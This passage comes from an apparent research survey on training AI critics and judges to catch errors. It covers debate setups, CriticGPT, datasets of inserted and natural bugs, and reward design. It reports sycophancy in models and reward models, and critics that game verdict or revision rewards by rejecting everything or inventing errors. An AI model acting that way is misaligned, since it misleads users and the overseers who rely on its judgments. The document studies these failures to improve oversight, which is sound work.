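In the three pairs that improved, the critic mainly reduced false approvals. As a share of all verdicts, these fell from 16.0% to 8.7% for the larger Qwen pair, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini, and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Claude. False rejections changed by less than three percentage points.

In one programming task, for example, the program had to build a tree of $n$ connected nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The actor's code rejected only totals below $n$, although the smallest possible total is $2n-1$. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and one trivial case, then approved the code. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried three nodes and a total of 3, found that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the code.

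Elasky and colleagues infer that a critic improves a judge's verdicts only if it is better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. The Claude critic approved about half of the wrong answers but still improved the judge's verdicts, because the judge did worse alone. In the two pairs that did not improve, the critic was no better than the judge.

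Those two judges also did less checking when a critic was present. Among the correct verdicts under review, the share in which gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking fell from 82% without a critic to 31% with one. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 67% to 53%. The other three judges did their own checking in 88–100% of cases either way.

In one case, the judge approved an actor's program that printed 4 for an input of 0, when the correct output was 1. The critic had identified the input that broke the program, so the false approval was the judge's fault. The judge had replied with a table of checks that showed a special rule for zero, but the program had no such rule.

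The researchers present these conditions as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the data cannot show whether the failure of just one would prevent an improvement. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a summary by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal for an online forum, instead emphasizes that the judge must be above some threshold of ability. But the paper reports that the judges' raw ability does not predict which pairs improved. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone and still benefited from a critic.

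The gain also depends on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the actor's defense and look for a specific input on which the code failed. When the researchers removed these instructions for the larger Qwen pair, the judge did better under consultancy and about the same with a critic, so the gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, so those gains may be inflated too. When the judge was the same model as the critic, the gain was 3.3 points with the original prompt and a statistically insignificant 1.9 with the simpler one. This fits the idea that a critic helps little when the judge is equally capable.

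One independent critique was enough for judging finished answers, and further argument made no measurable difference. In the three pairs that improved, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement agreed 94–99% of the time with judges who also saw the later rebuttals. The experiment did not test whether rebuttals would help in training.

### Confident wording and trusted sources

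A *sycophantic critique* approves an answer because of how it is presented or who gave it, rather than its content. Sharma and colleagues tested for this by asking five AI assistants to comment on math solutions, arguments and poems. Comments on the same text were more positive when the user claimed to have written it or to like it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.

*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) separates the effects of tone and source. A model answered multiple-choice questions after reading a note that recommended a wrong answer. Its error rate was 0.9% without a note and 6.6% with a hesitant note from another participant. An assertive note from the session's organizer, in the same place, raised it to 49.9%. When the organizer's note also gave a false reason and came before the question, the model was wrong 90.0% of the time.

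On average, assertive wording raised the error rate by 16 points if the note gave no reason and by 27 if it did. Naming an authority as the source raised it by about 10 points without a reason and 25 with one. The effect was nearly the same whether that authority was the organizer or a professor of the subject. These results come from one model in one language, and the model was answering questions, not judging answers. But a critic also reads someone else's conclusion before reaching its own, so the same influences could affect its verdict.

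*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) had models judge two candidate answers, one of which the researchers had reworded to sound more confident. With an ordinary prompt, the rewording shifted the probability of the verdicts by 4 to 11 points. The best prompt reduced the shift to 2 points or less, while another increased it to between 8 and 14. The judges' explanations also changed, even when the verdict did not. An explanation may therefore reflect the confident wording without mentioning it, so rerunning a critic with different wording is a better test of this influence than asking for its reasons.

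Critics can be misled even when they have tools to check the work. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge that could inspect a database confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows correctly, but still rejected the work because a note from a supposed expert had suggested that something was wrong. A note of praise could presumably lead a judge to approve incorrect work in the same way.

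### Learning to agree from preference data

Part of this tendency probably comes from training on human preferences. Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset in which people had marked the more helpful one. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a model that predicts which response people prefer:

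$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if response B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature matters, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. People also preferred truthful responses, other things being equal.

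Anthropic trained a reward model for its assistant Claude 2 partly on human preferences. When researchers selected responses that the reward model scored highly, or trained a model to produce them, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Human preferences therefore seem to be one of several causes of sycophancy.

More recent reward models still have the problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five public ones, four of them close to the state of the art. For each reward model, it kept only the questions on which the right answer got the highest score, then added a message in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The reward models then agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. An actor trained on these scores would often score higher by repeating the user's mistake than by correcting it.

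The highest figure is hard to interpret because it comes from an older reward model that agreed with users' *right* suggestions only 60% of the time, even though it had answered all of those questions correctly without help. Its judgment seems to have become unreliable whenever the user suggested anything. The 24% figure is easier to interpret because the reward model behind it agreed with 96% of right suggestions.

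Fein and colleagues also found that the reward models favored confident wording. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the right answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the more direct one higher. The researchers reduced this bias by removing a hedging-related pattern from the models' internal activity. The same method did not work for the bias toward agreeing with the user, because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

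*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reaches a similar result by a different method. The researchers took prompts containing a misconception and, for each one, generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on a substantial share of the prompts.

Using AI preferences instead of human ones does not necessarily solve the problem. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences Google's Gemma expressed while following the written principles that Anthropic uses for Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, but the reward model still gave it a positive weight. Because the reward model scored named behaviors separately, the researchers could see that weight and replace it with a penalty. The penalty reduced the trained models' sensitivity to the user's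 opinion but did not eliminate it.

All of this evidence concerns assistants and reward models responding to a user. A critic built from such an assistant would plausibly also be too agreeable, but these studies did not test that. Actors can also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, which is a separate problem from the judge's own training.

### Is "sycophancy" the right word?

Calling many of these false approvals sycophancy would suggest the wrong remedy. Sycophancy means flattering someone to win favor, and a critic that grades another model's answer may have nobody to please. The models in Jin and colleagues' study approved their own errors without knowing who had written them, and Jeffries's critics could not have known what the search tool left out.

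Even giving in to a user may have another explanation. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, first measured how settled each of seven models was on a question. They asked it 50 or 100 times and calculated the *entropy* of its answers:

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

Here $p(a)$ is the share of attempts that gave answer $a$. $H$ is 0 if every attempt gives the same answer and 1 if the attempts split evenly between two answers. The researchers then had a user suggest a wrong answer. Across four sets of questions, the models switched to it 10–29% of the time on average when their earlier answers had all agreed, and 30–40% when they had not all agreed.

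Guo and colleagues call switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" and attribute other switching partly to uncertainty. The distinction is useful, but a model that gives the same answer 100 times can still have reason to reconsider when someone disagrees. Both kinds of switching became more common when the user appeared to be an expert or the suggestion was more plausible, which is consistent with the models treating the suggestion as evidence. Agreement is a fault only when the claim should be corrected, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labels each user claim for validity before grading the model's response.

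Sycophancy also seems to be more than one trait. Huang and Zhang compared users who stated the opposite opinion with users who merely disputed the model's answer. The models' rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. A stated opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changing its verdict by 38.1 points, but a mild challenge raised it by only 4.7. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more sensitive to the challenge.

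Deferring to a source may also differ from agreeing with a user, as *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) argues. The paper tests the two with matched prompts. In one pair, both prompts quote the same sentence containing a wrong answer, but one attributes it to a verified expert source and the other to the user. This kind of comparison can show whose opinion affects a critic without assuming that the critic wants to please anyone.

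The word "sycophantic" is still useful if it describes the cause of a verdict and not a motive. A critique is sycophantic if the critic would have rejected the same content with a different tone or author. By that definition, a critic can be sycophantic with no user present, and blind spots, missing facts and frame inheritance are separate problems. Hiding the author's name and rewriting the answer in neutral language should reduce sycophantic approvals, but neither would have helped the first critic see that 45 km/h was wrong.

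## Making training data with known errors

To reward a critic for finding an error, someone has to know what the error is. A grader with only an answer key would also reward the critic that made up a reason to reject the incorrect answer of 45 km/h.

Critiques that reach the right verdict for the wrong reason can be common. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 language models to review chip designs written in the hardware language Verilog. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41% of them. Rewards based on the verdict alone would have gone to many critiques with wrong explanations.

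### Where known errors come from

Developers have four main sources of wrong answers for training:

| Source | What the developer knows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that people insert | What the error is and where | They may differ from the actor's own errors |
| Errors that the actor makes naturally | Nothing, until someone finds the error | People find the easy errors first |
| Answers checked against a key or tests | Whether the answer is right | The check doesn't explain the error |
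| Work graded by experts | A score, often with comments | Expert time is expensive, and experts disagree |

A critic will eventually have to find errors that models make naturally, but these can be scarce. *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026), a study of models that reason about sound, started from 50,000 questions. Letting the model answer each question once yielded only 4,100 usable examples of wrong reasoning, while having another model write wrong reasoning on purpose yielded 31,400.

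An answer key or a set of tests is easy to apply to many answers, and developers have tried to use it to label individual steps as well as whole answers. In *Monte Carlo estimation*, a model completes a partial solution many times, and the share of completions that reach the right answer becomes the label for the latest step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes how a wrong step can get a good label because the model recovers from it, and a right step can get a bad label because the model makes a mistake later.

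*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared three kinds of labels for training models that score each step of a solution. Models trained on human labels were best at finding wrong steps, despite having the least data. Those trained on labels from a language model came second, and those trained on Monte Carlo labels came last, despite having the most data. The ranking reversed when the models were used to pick the best of eight finished answers. Labels that are good enough for choosing between answers may therefore be too inaccurate to train a critic to find errors.

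Tests can also fail correct work. Mahmud started with 120 pairs of designs, each with one that passed a simulation and one that failed. In six pairs, the failing design was logically correct and had failed only because of how the simulator handled details such as delays. Those six designs accounted for half of the "bugs" that the 12 models had missed. A critic trained on such labels would lose reward for correctly judging that these designs had no bugs.

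Experts can grade work that has no answer key, such as mathematical proofs. But the researchers who scored AI safety proposals for *TASTE* often disagreed with each other, and a critic trained on grades like theirs would also learn from the mistaken ones.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

OpenAI chose inserted errors for CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family that reviewed code written by ChatGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, wanted a method that would also work on open-ended tasks with no answer key. They hired contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language Python. The process had six steps:

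1. A contractor took a question and ChatGPT's code for it, and edited the code to introduce a subtle bug.
2. The contractor described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.
3. The contractor checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. If the critic caught it every time, the contractor was supposed to write a trickier one.
4. The same contractor ranked four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one based on the contractor's own description. They also rated whether each critique caught the bug, missed other severe problems, or contained nitpicks or invented errors.
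5. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings.
6. They optimized the critic against the reward model with PPO.

The third step made the bugs noticeably subtler, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce it. They twice updated the critic used in that step, so many of the later bugs had to get past an early version of CriticGPT.

Contractors ranked critiques more reliably when they had a description of the bug, agreeing more often about which critique was better. A contractor who reads a critique of unfamiliar code may not be able to tell whether an obscure complaint is valid, or to notice what the critique left out. The description lets the contractor at least check whether the critique mentions the bug.

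In one example from the paper, the finished critic, CriticGPT, found an error that ChatGPT had made by itself. The task was to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code used `startswith()` to check whether the file's full path began with "/safedir", so a file in a directory called `/safedir_old` would also pass. CriticGPT warned that an attacker could exploit similar directory names, or symlinks (entries that redirect to another location). It suggested `os.path.commonpath()`, which compares whole directory names. That would fix the problem with similar names but not, by itself, the one with symlinks. The full critique also included a complaint that the code opened files only for reading, and the researchers acknowledge that it overstated the severity of its other points.

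### What CriticGPT achieved

The researchers tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on natural bugs that a contractor had previously caught in ChatGPT's code. Contractors preferred its critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases on natural bugs and more than 80% on inserted ones. OpenAI's public summary, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), also reports 63% on natural bugs, but that figure is for a comparison with ChatGPT's critiques, and the two results happened to be almost the same.

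The human reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know particular Python libraries. The training also helped the critic a lot. A rough extrapolation suggests that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT.

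CriticGPT also found problems outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found that the critique identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

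The 24% figure covers only answers that the critic had complained about, while the 6% figure has no such filter. The comparison shows that the critic could direct people to answers worth a second look, but not that reading a critique made a reviewer four times as likely to notice a given error. In the other 76% of cases where the critic complained, the complaint did not reveal a substantial problem.

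To test whether the inserted bugs were necessary, the researchers trained critics only on unaltered code. These critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, though GPT-4 rather than people did the rating in this comparison. The researchers suspect that contractors' disagreements about unaltered code led to a worse reward model.

CriticGPT invented fewer errors than ChatGPT but many more than people did. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT started from its comments and could edit, delete or add to them. They often deleted comments and less often added them. These teams invented fewer errors than CriticGPT alone but more than people working alone. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and more comprehensive than those of people working alone. Other contractors preferred the teams' critiques to unassisted ones in 60% of cases, about the same rate as for CriticGPT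 alone.

In a harder test, contractors saw two solutions to a competition programming problem, one right and one wrong, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic barely changed their accuracy. The researchers had sampled many solutions to each problem to find one that worked, but only one critique per solution, so the remaining bugs may have been too hard for the critic to find.

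CriticGPT also handled only short pieces of code whose errors it could point to in one place.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues developed Force Sampling Beam Search to control this trade-off without retraining the critic.

CriticGPT's critiques quote a passage of the answer, comment on it, and move on to another passage. The search begins by forcing the critic to start a quotation, so that it cannot simply approve the code. The critic then writes four different continuations, and the search keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It removes their endings, forces each to start another quotation, and has the critic write four continuations of each. After three such rounds, there are $4 + 3 \times 8 = 28$ critiques to choose from. The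 search selects the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda h$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of quoted passages, and $\lambda$ is a bonus for each passage.

Suppose a critique with one passage scores 2.0 and a critique with four passages scores 1.4. A bonus of 0.1 per passage puts the short critique ahead, 2.1 to 1.8, while a bonus of 0.3 puts the long one ahead, 2.6 to 2.3. A higher bonus therefore favors longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also include more nitpicks and invented errors.

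The researchers tried four settings, which averaged between two and five passages, and used the one that averaged four for most of their results. Without the search, CriticGPT was more cautious and could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT. Contractors working with CriticGPT achieved a better combination of comprehensiveness and accuracy than the models alone did at any setting.

McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT. Collecting data and training a model for each setting to find out would have been too expensive.

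### How inserted errors differ from natural ones

The bugs inserted into CriticGPT's training data were more severe than the natural ones and harder for people to catch, partly because the researchers chose only natural bugs that a person had already caught once. The difference still affected CriticGPT, which, without the search, learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

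Inserted errors can also be too easy to find. In the same 42 chip designs, Mahmud compared natural faults, nearly all of which other language models had made while writing the designs, with faults that a program had inserted by changing a single operation. The 12 models tested missed 28 of 504 natural faults but only 9 of 504 inserted ones. An inserted fault changes one visible symbol, while a natural one is in code that a model wrote to look right.

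Researchers ran into this problem before language models could write critiques. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) trained a classifier to detect places where a program uses the wrong variable. It was almost perfect on inserted bugs, but on real bugs from GitHub its precision fell by 7% and its recall by 56%. When the researchers added enough correct code to make bugs as rare as they are in practice, precision fell to 3%.

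Training in two phases gave better results. The first phase used about 147,000 inserted bugs and as many correct functions. The second used only 626 real bugs, along with about 119,000 correct functions to reflect how rare bugs are. Leaving out either phase, or mixing the two, gave worse results. This suggests that inserted errors are useful for teaching the basic task, and that even a small number of natural errors can then correct for how the inserted ones differ.

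Making inserted errors look like natural ones may not be enough to teach a model to correct itself. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to solve multiplication problems and Sudoku puzzles step by step. They inserted errors into a fifth of the training solutions, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. They designed these errors after studying the ones that models made on their own. On multiplication, a sample of 10,000 inserted errors included exact copies of at least 95% of each model's natural errors.

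The models learned to recognize the inserted errors but often missed natural ones:

| Model and task | Inserted errors recognized | Natural errors recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The result for Gemma 3 is especially striking because the sampled insertions had reproduced 99% of its natural errors. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the context in which the errors appeared. They inserted errors at random steps, including many that the model would normally get right, whereas natural errors occur at steps where the model is likely to produce a wrong result. Whatever makes the model likely to write that result may also make it likely to accept the result when checking. These were very small models checking their own work as they wrote it, so a separate critic might do better.

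In a more encouraging comparison, *Aegis* (2025) inserted errors into the work of teams of AI agents and converted the records, along with records of real failures, into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The two kinds of record did not form separate groups. But Wu and colleagues' models failed on natural errors even when the inserted ones matched them digit for digit, so similar embeddings don't guarantee that a critic will generalize.

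### Errors made by models

McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert bugs, which might make the inserted bugs more like those that models write by accident. Model-written errors are also easy to produce in large numbers. *FormalRx* (2026) started with 17,000 mathematical statements, each with a correct translation into a formal language that a computer can check. Claude Sonnet 4 worked through a list of error types and wrote 70,000 faulty translations. About 56,000 compiled, and 52,521 passed a second model's check of the error label.

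A model told to insert an error may still produce an artificial one. To avoid this, in *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent add features to existing software and kept the result whenever it broke one of the software's tests. Claude Sonnet 4 could fix 41% of these accidental bugs, compared with 55% of the bugs the agent had inserted on purpose. The accidental bugs were also more varied. A model trained on them did 2% better than one trained on about twice as many examples of other bugs.

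However, Sonwane and colleagues trained models to fix bugs, not to write critiques. The code changes that introduced accidental bugs were also about ten times as long as those that introduced deliberate ones, which may partly explain why the accidental bugs were harder.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) gets natural errors from failed repairs. One agent inserts bugs and another tries to fix them. The first agent gets the most reward when the second succeeds only occasionally, which discourages both trivial and impossible bugs. When a repair fails, the broken code becomes a new training problem, and the new bug is a mistake the second agent made while trying to write working code.

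Developers can also filter the errors they already have. *RXSynth* (2026), a collection of Java bugs, draws on earlier experiments with inserted bugs. In those experiments, bugs chosen for their similarity to real ones were better training data than a larger, unfiltered set.

### Why the data must include right and wrong answers

A critic trained only on wrong answers could earn full reward by rejecting everything. Training only on right answers pushes a model toward accepting everything, as a 2025 experiment showed. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. In some training examples, the user asked for the answer. In others, the user proposed an answer and asked the model to confirm it, and because the user was always right, the model always agreed.

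The training made the model better at mathematics, but it also taught the model to confirm wrong answers. The researchers counted only cases where the model answered correctly when asked directly, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the result. The effect also appeared on other mathematics questions and, to a lesser degree, on questions about capital cities and medical advice.

The researchers then added examples in which the model corrected users who were wrong about capital cities, but only examples that corrected wrong divisors stopped it from confirming wrong divisors. The effect sizes varied a lot between training runs, but the result suggests that a critic needs examples of rejecting wrong answers in each kind of task it will review.

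Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, used the same recipe to make larger models sycophantic. About 20 examples, repeated ten times, were often enough for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They then applied *consistency training*, which teaches a model to respond in similar ways to related prompts and often uses the model's own answers as examples. This reduced sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs. In one comparison, it made an 8-billion-parameter base model much more sycophantic but had almost no average effect on the version already trained as an assistant. Training a model on its own outputs can therefore strengthen a bias it learned from one-sided data.

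Some models reject too many correct answers even before critic training. Across Mahmud's final set of 114 pairs, the 12 models rejected correct designs 325 times and approved faulty ones only 59 times. GPT-4.1 rejected 59% of the correct designs. Correcting a bias like this requires training data that includes right answers and a penalty for rejecting them. Pairing a right and a wrong answer to the same question also prevents the critic from guessing the verdict from the question alone.

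### A checklist for building a dataset

1. **Describe each error before anyone rates a critique.** Record where it is, why it is wrong and what would fix it.
2. **Check the original answer as well as the altered one.** If the original already had an error, a critic that finds it will appear to have invented it. When an answer fails a test, make sure that the answer is at fault and not the test.
3. **Test the difficulty on the current critic.** Run it several times on each answer, and favor errors that it catches only some of the time. Repeat this as the critic improves.
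4. **Look for accidental clues.** McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish altered code from unaltered code. Small classifiers struggled, which suggests that the edits left no obvious traces.
5. **Balance the types of error.** *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) generated logic errors from templates, then reduced the share of the most common types in its 20,000 examples. It kept rarer ones such as circular reasoning.
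6. **Include right answers in every subject and format.** Some should look suspicious and some wrong answers should look polished, so that the critic can't rely on appearance.
7. **Finish training on natural errors.** Collect them from the actor that the critic will review, and update them when the actor changes.
8. **Keep a separate test set of natural errors.** Use a realistic share of right answers, and take the questions from different sources than the training data. He and colleagues put each software project entirely in either the training set or the test set, so that the classifier could not benefit from having seen similar code.

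## Rewarding right verdicts and useful feedback

Once a developer has answers labeled right or wrong, the simplest way to train a critic with reinforcement learning is to give it a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise.

### Paying for the verdict

*Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used this reward with GRPO. A language model wrote solutions to programming problems, and the researchers counted a solution as right if it passed more than 80% of the problem's tests. They set the threshold below 100% because correct programs sometimes failed when slow tests timed out, but this also meant that some programs with real bugs counted as right.

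The aim was to produce a better programmer, not a better critic. Only some of the training tasks asked the model for a critique. In the others, it wrote a program and earned the share of tests that the program passed. The table shows how the mix affected Qwen3-4B's average score on programming benchmarks:

| Share of critique tasks | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 44.8 |
| 0% | 45.7 |
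| 20% | 47.2 |
| 50% | 46.2 |
| 100% | 44.5 |

The model got better at writing programs when some of its practice was judging them, but not when all of it was. The benchmarks test only program writing, so the last row is weak evidence of how good a critic the model became.

Ruan and colleagues tested the 20% model as a critic. It wrote ten programs for each problem and 64 critiques of each program. Picking the program with the most approvals did not improve the results. The researchers conclude that language models cannot reliably judge their own finished answers without the reasoning that led to them or outside evidence.

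A critic for mathematics did better. In *Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), an actor wrote 16 solutions to each problem and a critic wrote 16 critiques of each solution. Each solution counted as a vote for its final answer, with a weight that depended on the share of its critiques that approved it. With a 7-billion-parameter actor, the weighted vote was right 63.0% of the time, compared with 61.8% for an ordinary majority vote. With a 1.5-billion-parameter actor, the figures were 58.2% and 55.7%. This critic could read the steps of each solution, which fits Ruan and colleagues' explanation. But it was also trained only to write critiques, so the two results don't settle whether the missing reasoning was the problem.

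Yang and colleagues found that their base models were too weak as critics to learn from the verdict reward alone. They therefore first gave a small model a reference solution, had it explain what was right or wrong in each solution, and kept only the explanations that ended in the correct verdict. Supervised fine-tuning on these explanations prepared the critic for reinforcement learning, which produced most of the gain. After fine-tuning alone, the weighted vote was about level with the majority vote (55.5% against 55.7% for the smaller actor).

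### The class-balance trap

The plain verdict reward has the same weakness as accuracy. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are right, $a$ the share of right answers that the critic approves, and $d$ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The average reward is

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,d$$

If 80% of the answers are right, a critic that approves everything earns an average reward of 0.8. A critic that approves 80% of the right answers and rejects half of the wrong ones earns 0.74. Training could therefore raise the second critic's reward by teaching it to stop looking for errors.

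When most answers are wrong, a critic can also get a high reward by rejecting nearly everything, as Yang and colleagues' critic learned to do. In Ruan and colleagues' experiment, the model that wrote the solutions solved only about 32% of the problems on its first try, so a critic that always rejected could have received an average reward of up to 0.68.

The remedy is to give the two classes equal weight, which changes the average reward to

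$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a + d)$$

A critic now scores 0.5 if it approves everything, rejects everything or flips a coin. The critic that catches half of the errors scores 0.65, so it is now rewarded for finding them.

Giving right and wrong answers equal total weight is still a choice about how much each kind of mistake matters. When 80% of answers are right, each wrong answer counts four times as much as each right one, so the critic does best by rejecting any answer it thinks has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. That suits a developer who is worried about false approvals, but it would not suit the search for rare valid results that Nie and colleagues studied, where false rejections had to stay under a limit.

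With GRPO, multiplying the rewards by class weights does not work. All the critiques in a group concern the same answer, so their rewards all get the same weight, which cancels when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The developer has to balance the data instead. Yang and colleagues did this by sampling equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, which stopped their critic from rejecting everything.

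Balanced verdict training can work without an answer key. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a model solve each problem 32 times, then labeled its most common answer right and its least common answer wrong. The same model critiqued equal numbers of solutions with each label and earned a reward when its verdict matched the label. If most of its critiques rejected the most common answer, the researchers dropped the problem because that answer was probably wrong.

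After this training, Qwen2.5-7B correctly judged 86.5% of its own answers on MATH500, a set of competition problems, up from 54.0%. By then, about 77% of its answers were right, so it could have scored about the same percentage by approving every answer. The critic had learned something, but less than a reader might infer from the 32-point rise.

On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the accuracy of its verdicts rose from 12.9% to 58.8%. Only 14.6% of the trained model's first answers were right, so rejecting every answer would have scored about 85%. The labels may explain the weak result, because training on them leads a critic to approve the kind of answer the model usually gives, which is usually wrong on hard problems.

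### Paying for a better rewrite

A reward for correct verdicts doesn't depend on how good the critic's explanation is. A developer can reward explanations without having people grade them, based on how the actor revises its answer. The actor answers, the critic comments, the actor rewrites its answer, and the critic gets a reward of 1 if the rewrite is right. This still requires an answer key or a set of tests, but people don't have to describe the errors, whereas contractors had to for CriticGPT.

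Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, built a critic for code in this way and called the method CTRL. The actor and the critic both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Training went as follows:

1. The researchers collected 18,820 programming problems with tests. The actor wrote programs for them, and the researchers ran the programs.
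2. They turned each result into a hint. For a program that passed every test, the hint recommended brief praise. For one that failed every test, it recommended a fresh start. For anything in between, it gave the error message, or a failed input with the expected and actual outputs.
3. The model wrote a critique with the hint in view, under instructions not to mention it. Each critique contained an analysis, suggestions and a verdict.
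4. Supervised fine-tuning taught the critic to write the same critiques without seeing the hints.
5. In the reinforcement learning stage, the actor wrote four programs per problem and the critic wrote eight critiques of each. The actor rewrote the program once for each critique, and a critique earned 1 if its rewrite passed every test.
6. GRPO compared the eight critiques of each program and updated the critic. The actor's weights never changed.

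Because the actor stays fixed, any improvement in its rewrites during training comes from the critiques, and the method needs no access to the actor's weights. Xie and colleagues tried PPO first, but its prediction network gave unstable estimates. They suspect this happened because a critique's value depends on its whole text, which makes it hard to assign credit to individual tokens.

They tested the critic on CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems. The last two columns are percentages of all programs:

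| Feedback to the actor | Pass rate | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | | |
| Raw test results | 8.97% | 2.42% | 1.33% |
| Untrained critic | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Untrained critic that sees test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |
| Critic after supervised fine-tuning | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
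| The same, three rounds of critique | 15.15% | 8.12% | 0.85% |

The untrained critic was the actor criticizing itself, and it barely helped. Its feedback led the actor to fix some programs but break almost a quarter of those that had been right. After supervised fine-tuning, the critic's feedback led to more fixes, but the actor broke 38% of the right programs. Reinforcement learning cut that to 11%. The final critic, which never saw test results, helped as much as an untrained critic that did. After five rounds of critique, the pass rate reached 16.24%, about twice the original rate.

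The critic also helped a stronger actor, GPT-4o, which passed 20.61% of the CodeContests problems alone, 23.03% after one critique and 25.45% after five. GPT-4o's own critiques made almost no difference. The trained critic helped less on LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, where it raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 32.32% to 33.39%, while the untrained Qwen critic raised it to 35.36%. Training had apparently fitted the critic to one kind of problem, or to one actor, and made it less useful for others.

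A revision reward can fail to penalize an invented error, as a critique published with the paper shows. The task was to count the stretches of a string of zeros and ones that contain at most $k$ zeros or at most $k$ ones. The program added the number of stretches that met each condition, so it counted twice any stretch that met both. The critic rejected the program and mentioned the overlap. It also falsely claimed that the program failed to consider every stretch, and advised checking all of them one by one. A program that followed this advice would be slower but correct, so the critique could earn full reward.

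Advice like this may also be one reason the rewritten programs ran more slowly. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of Qwen's programs timed out after the trained critic's feedback, up from 10.5% without feedback, though the overall pass rate still rose.

### How a revision reward can pay for bad judgment

Xie and colleagues' critic became much more helpful during reinforcement learning, but its verdicts hardly improved. Supervised fine-tuning had raised their macro-F1 from 0.61 to 0.69, and reinforcement learning left it at 0.69. F1 rose for one class and fell for the other. (The paper reports an F1 of 0.93 on passing programs and 0.45 on failing ones. That is impossible if only 8% of the programs pass, so the two columns are probably swapped.)

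A simple model shows why a revision reward may not improve verdicts. Suppose that the actor leaves an approved answer alone. If the critic rejects a wrong answer, the actor fixes it with probability $f$. If the critic rejects a right answer, the actor breaks it with probability $b$. When the critic thinks an answer has probability $w$ of being wrong, rejecting it changes the expected reward by

$$w f - (1-w)\,b$$

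so rejection pays whenever

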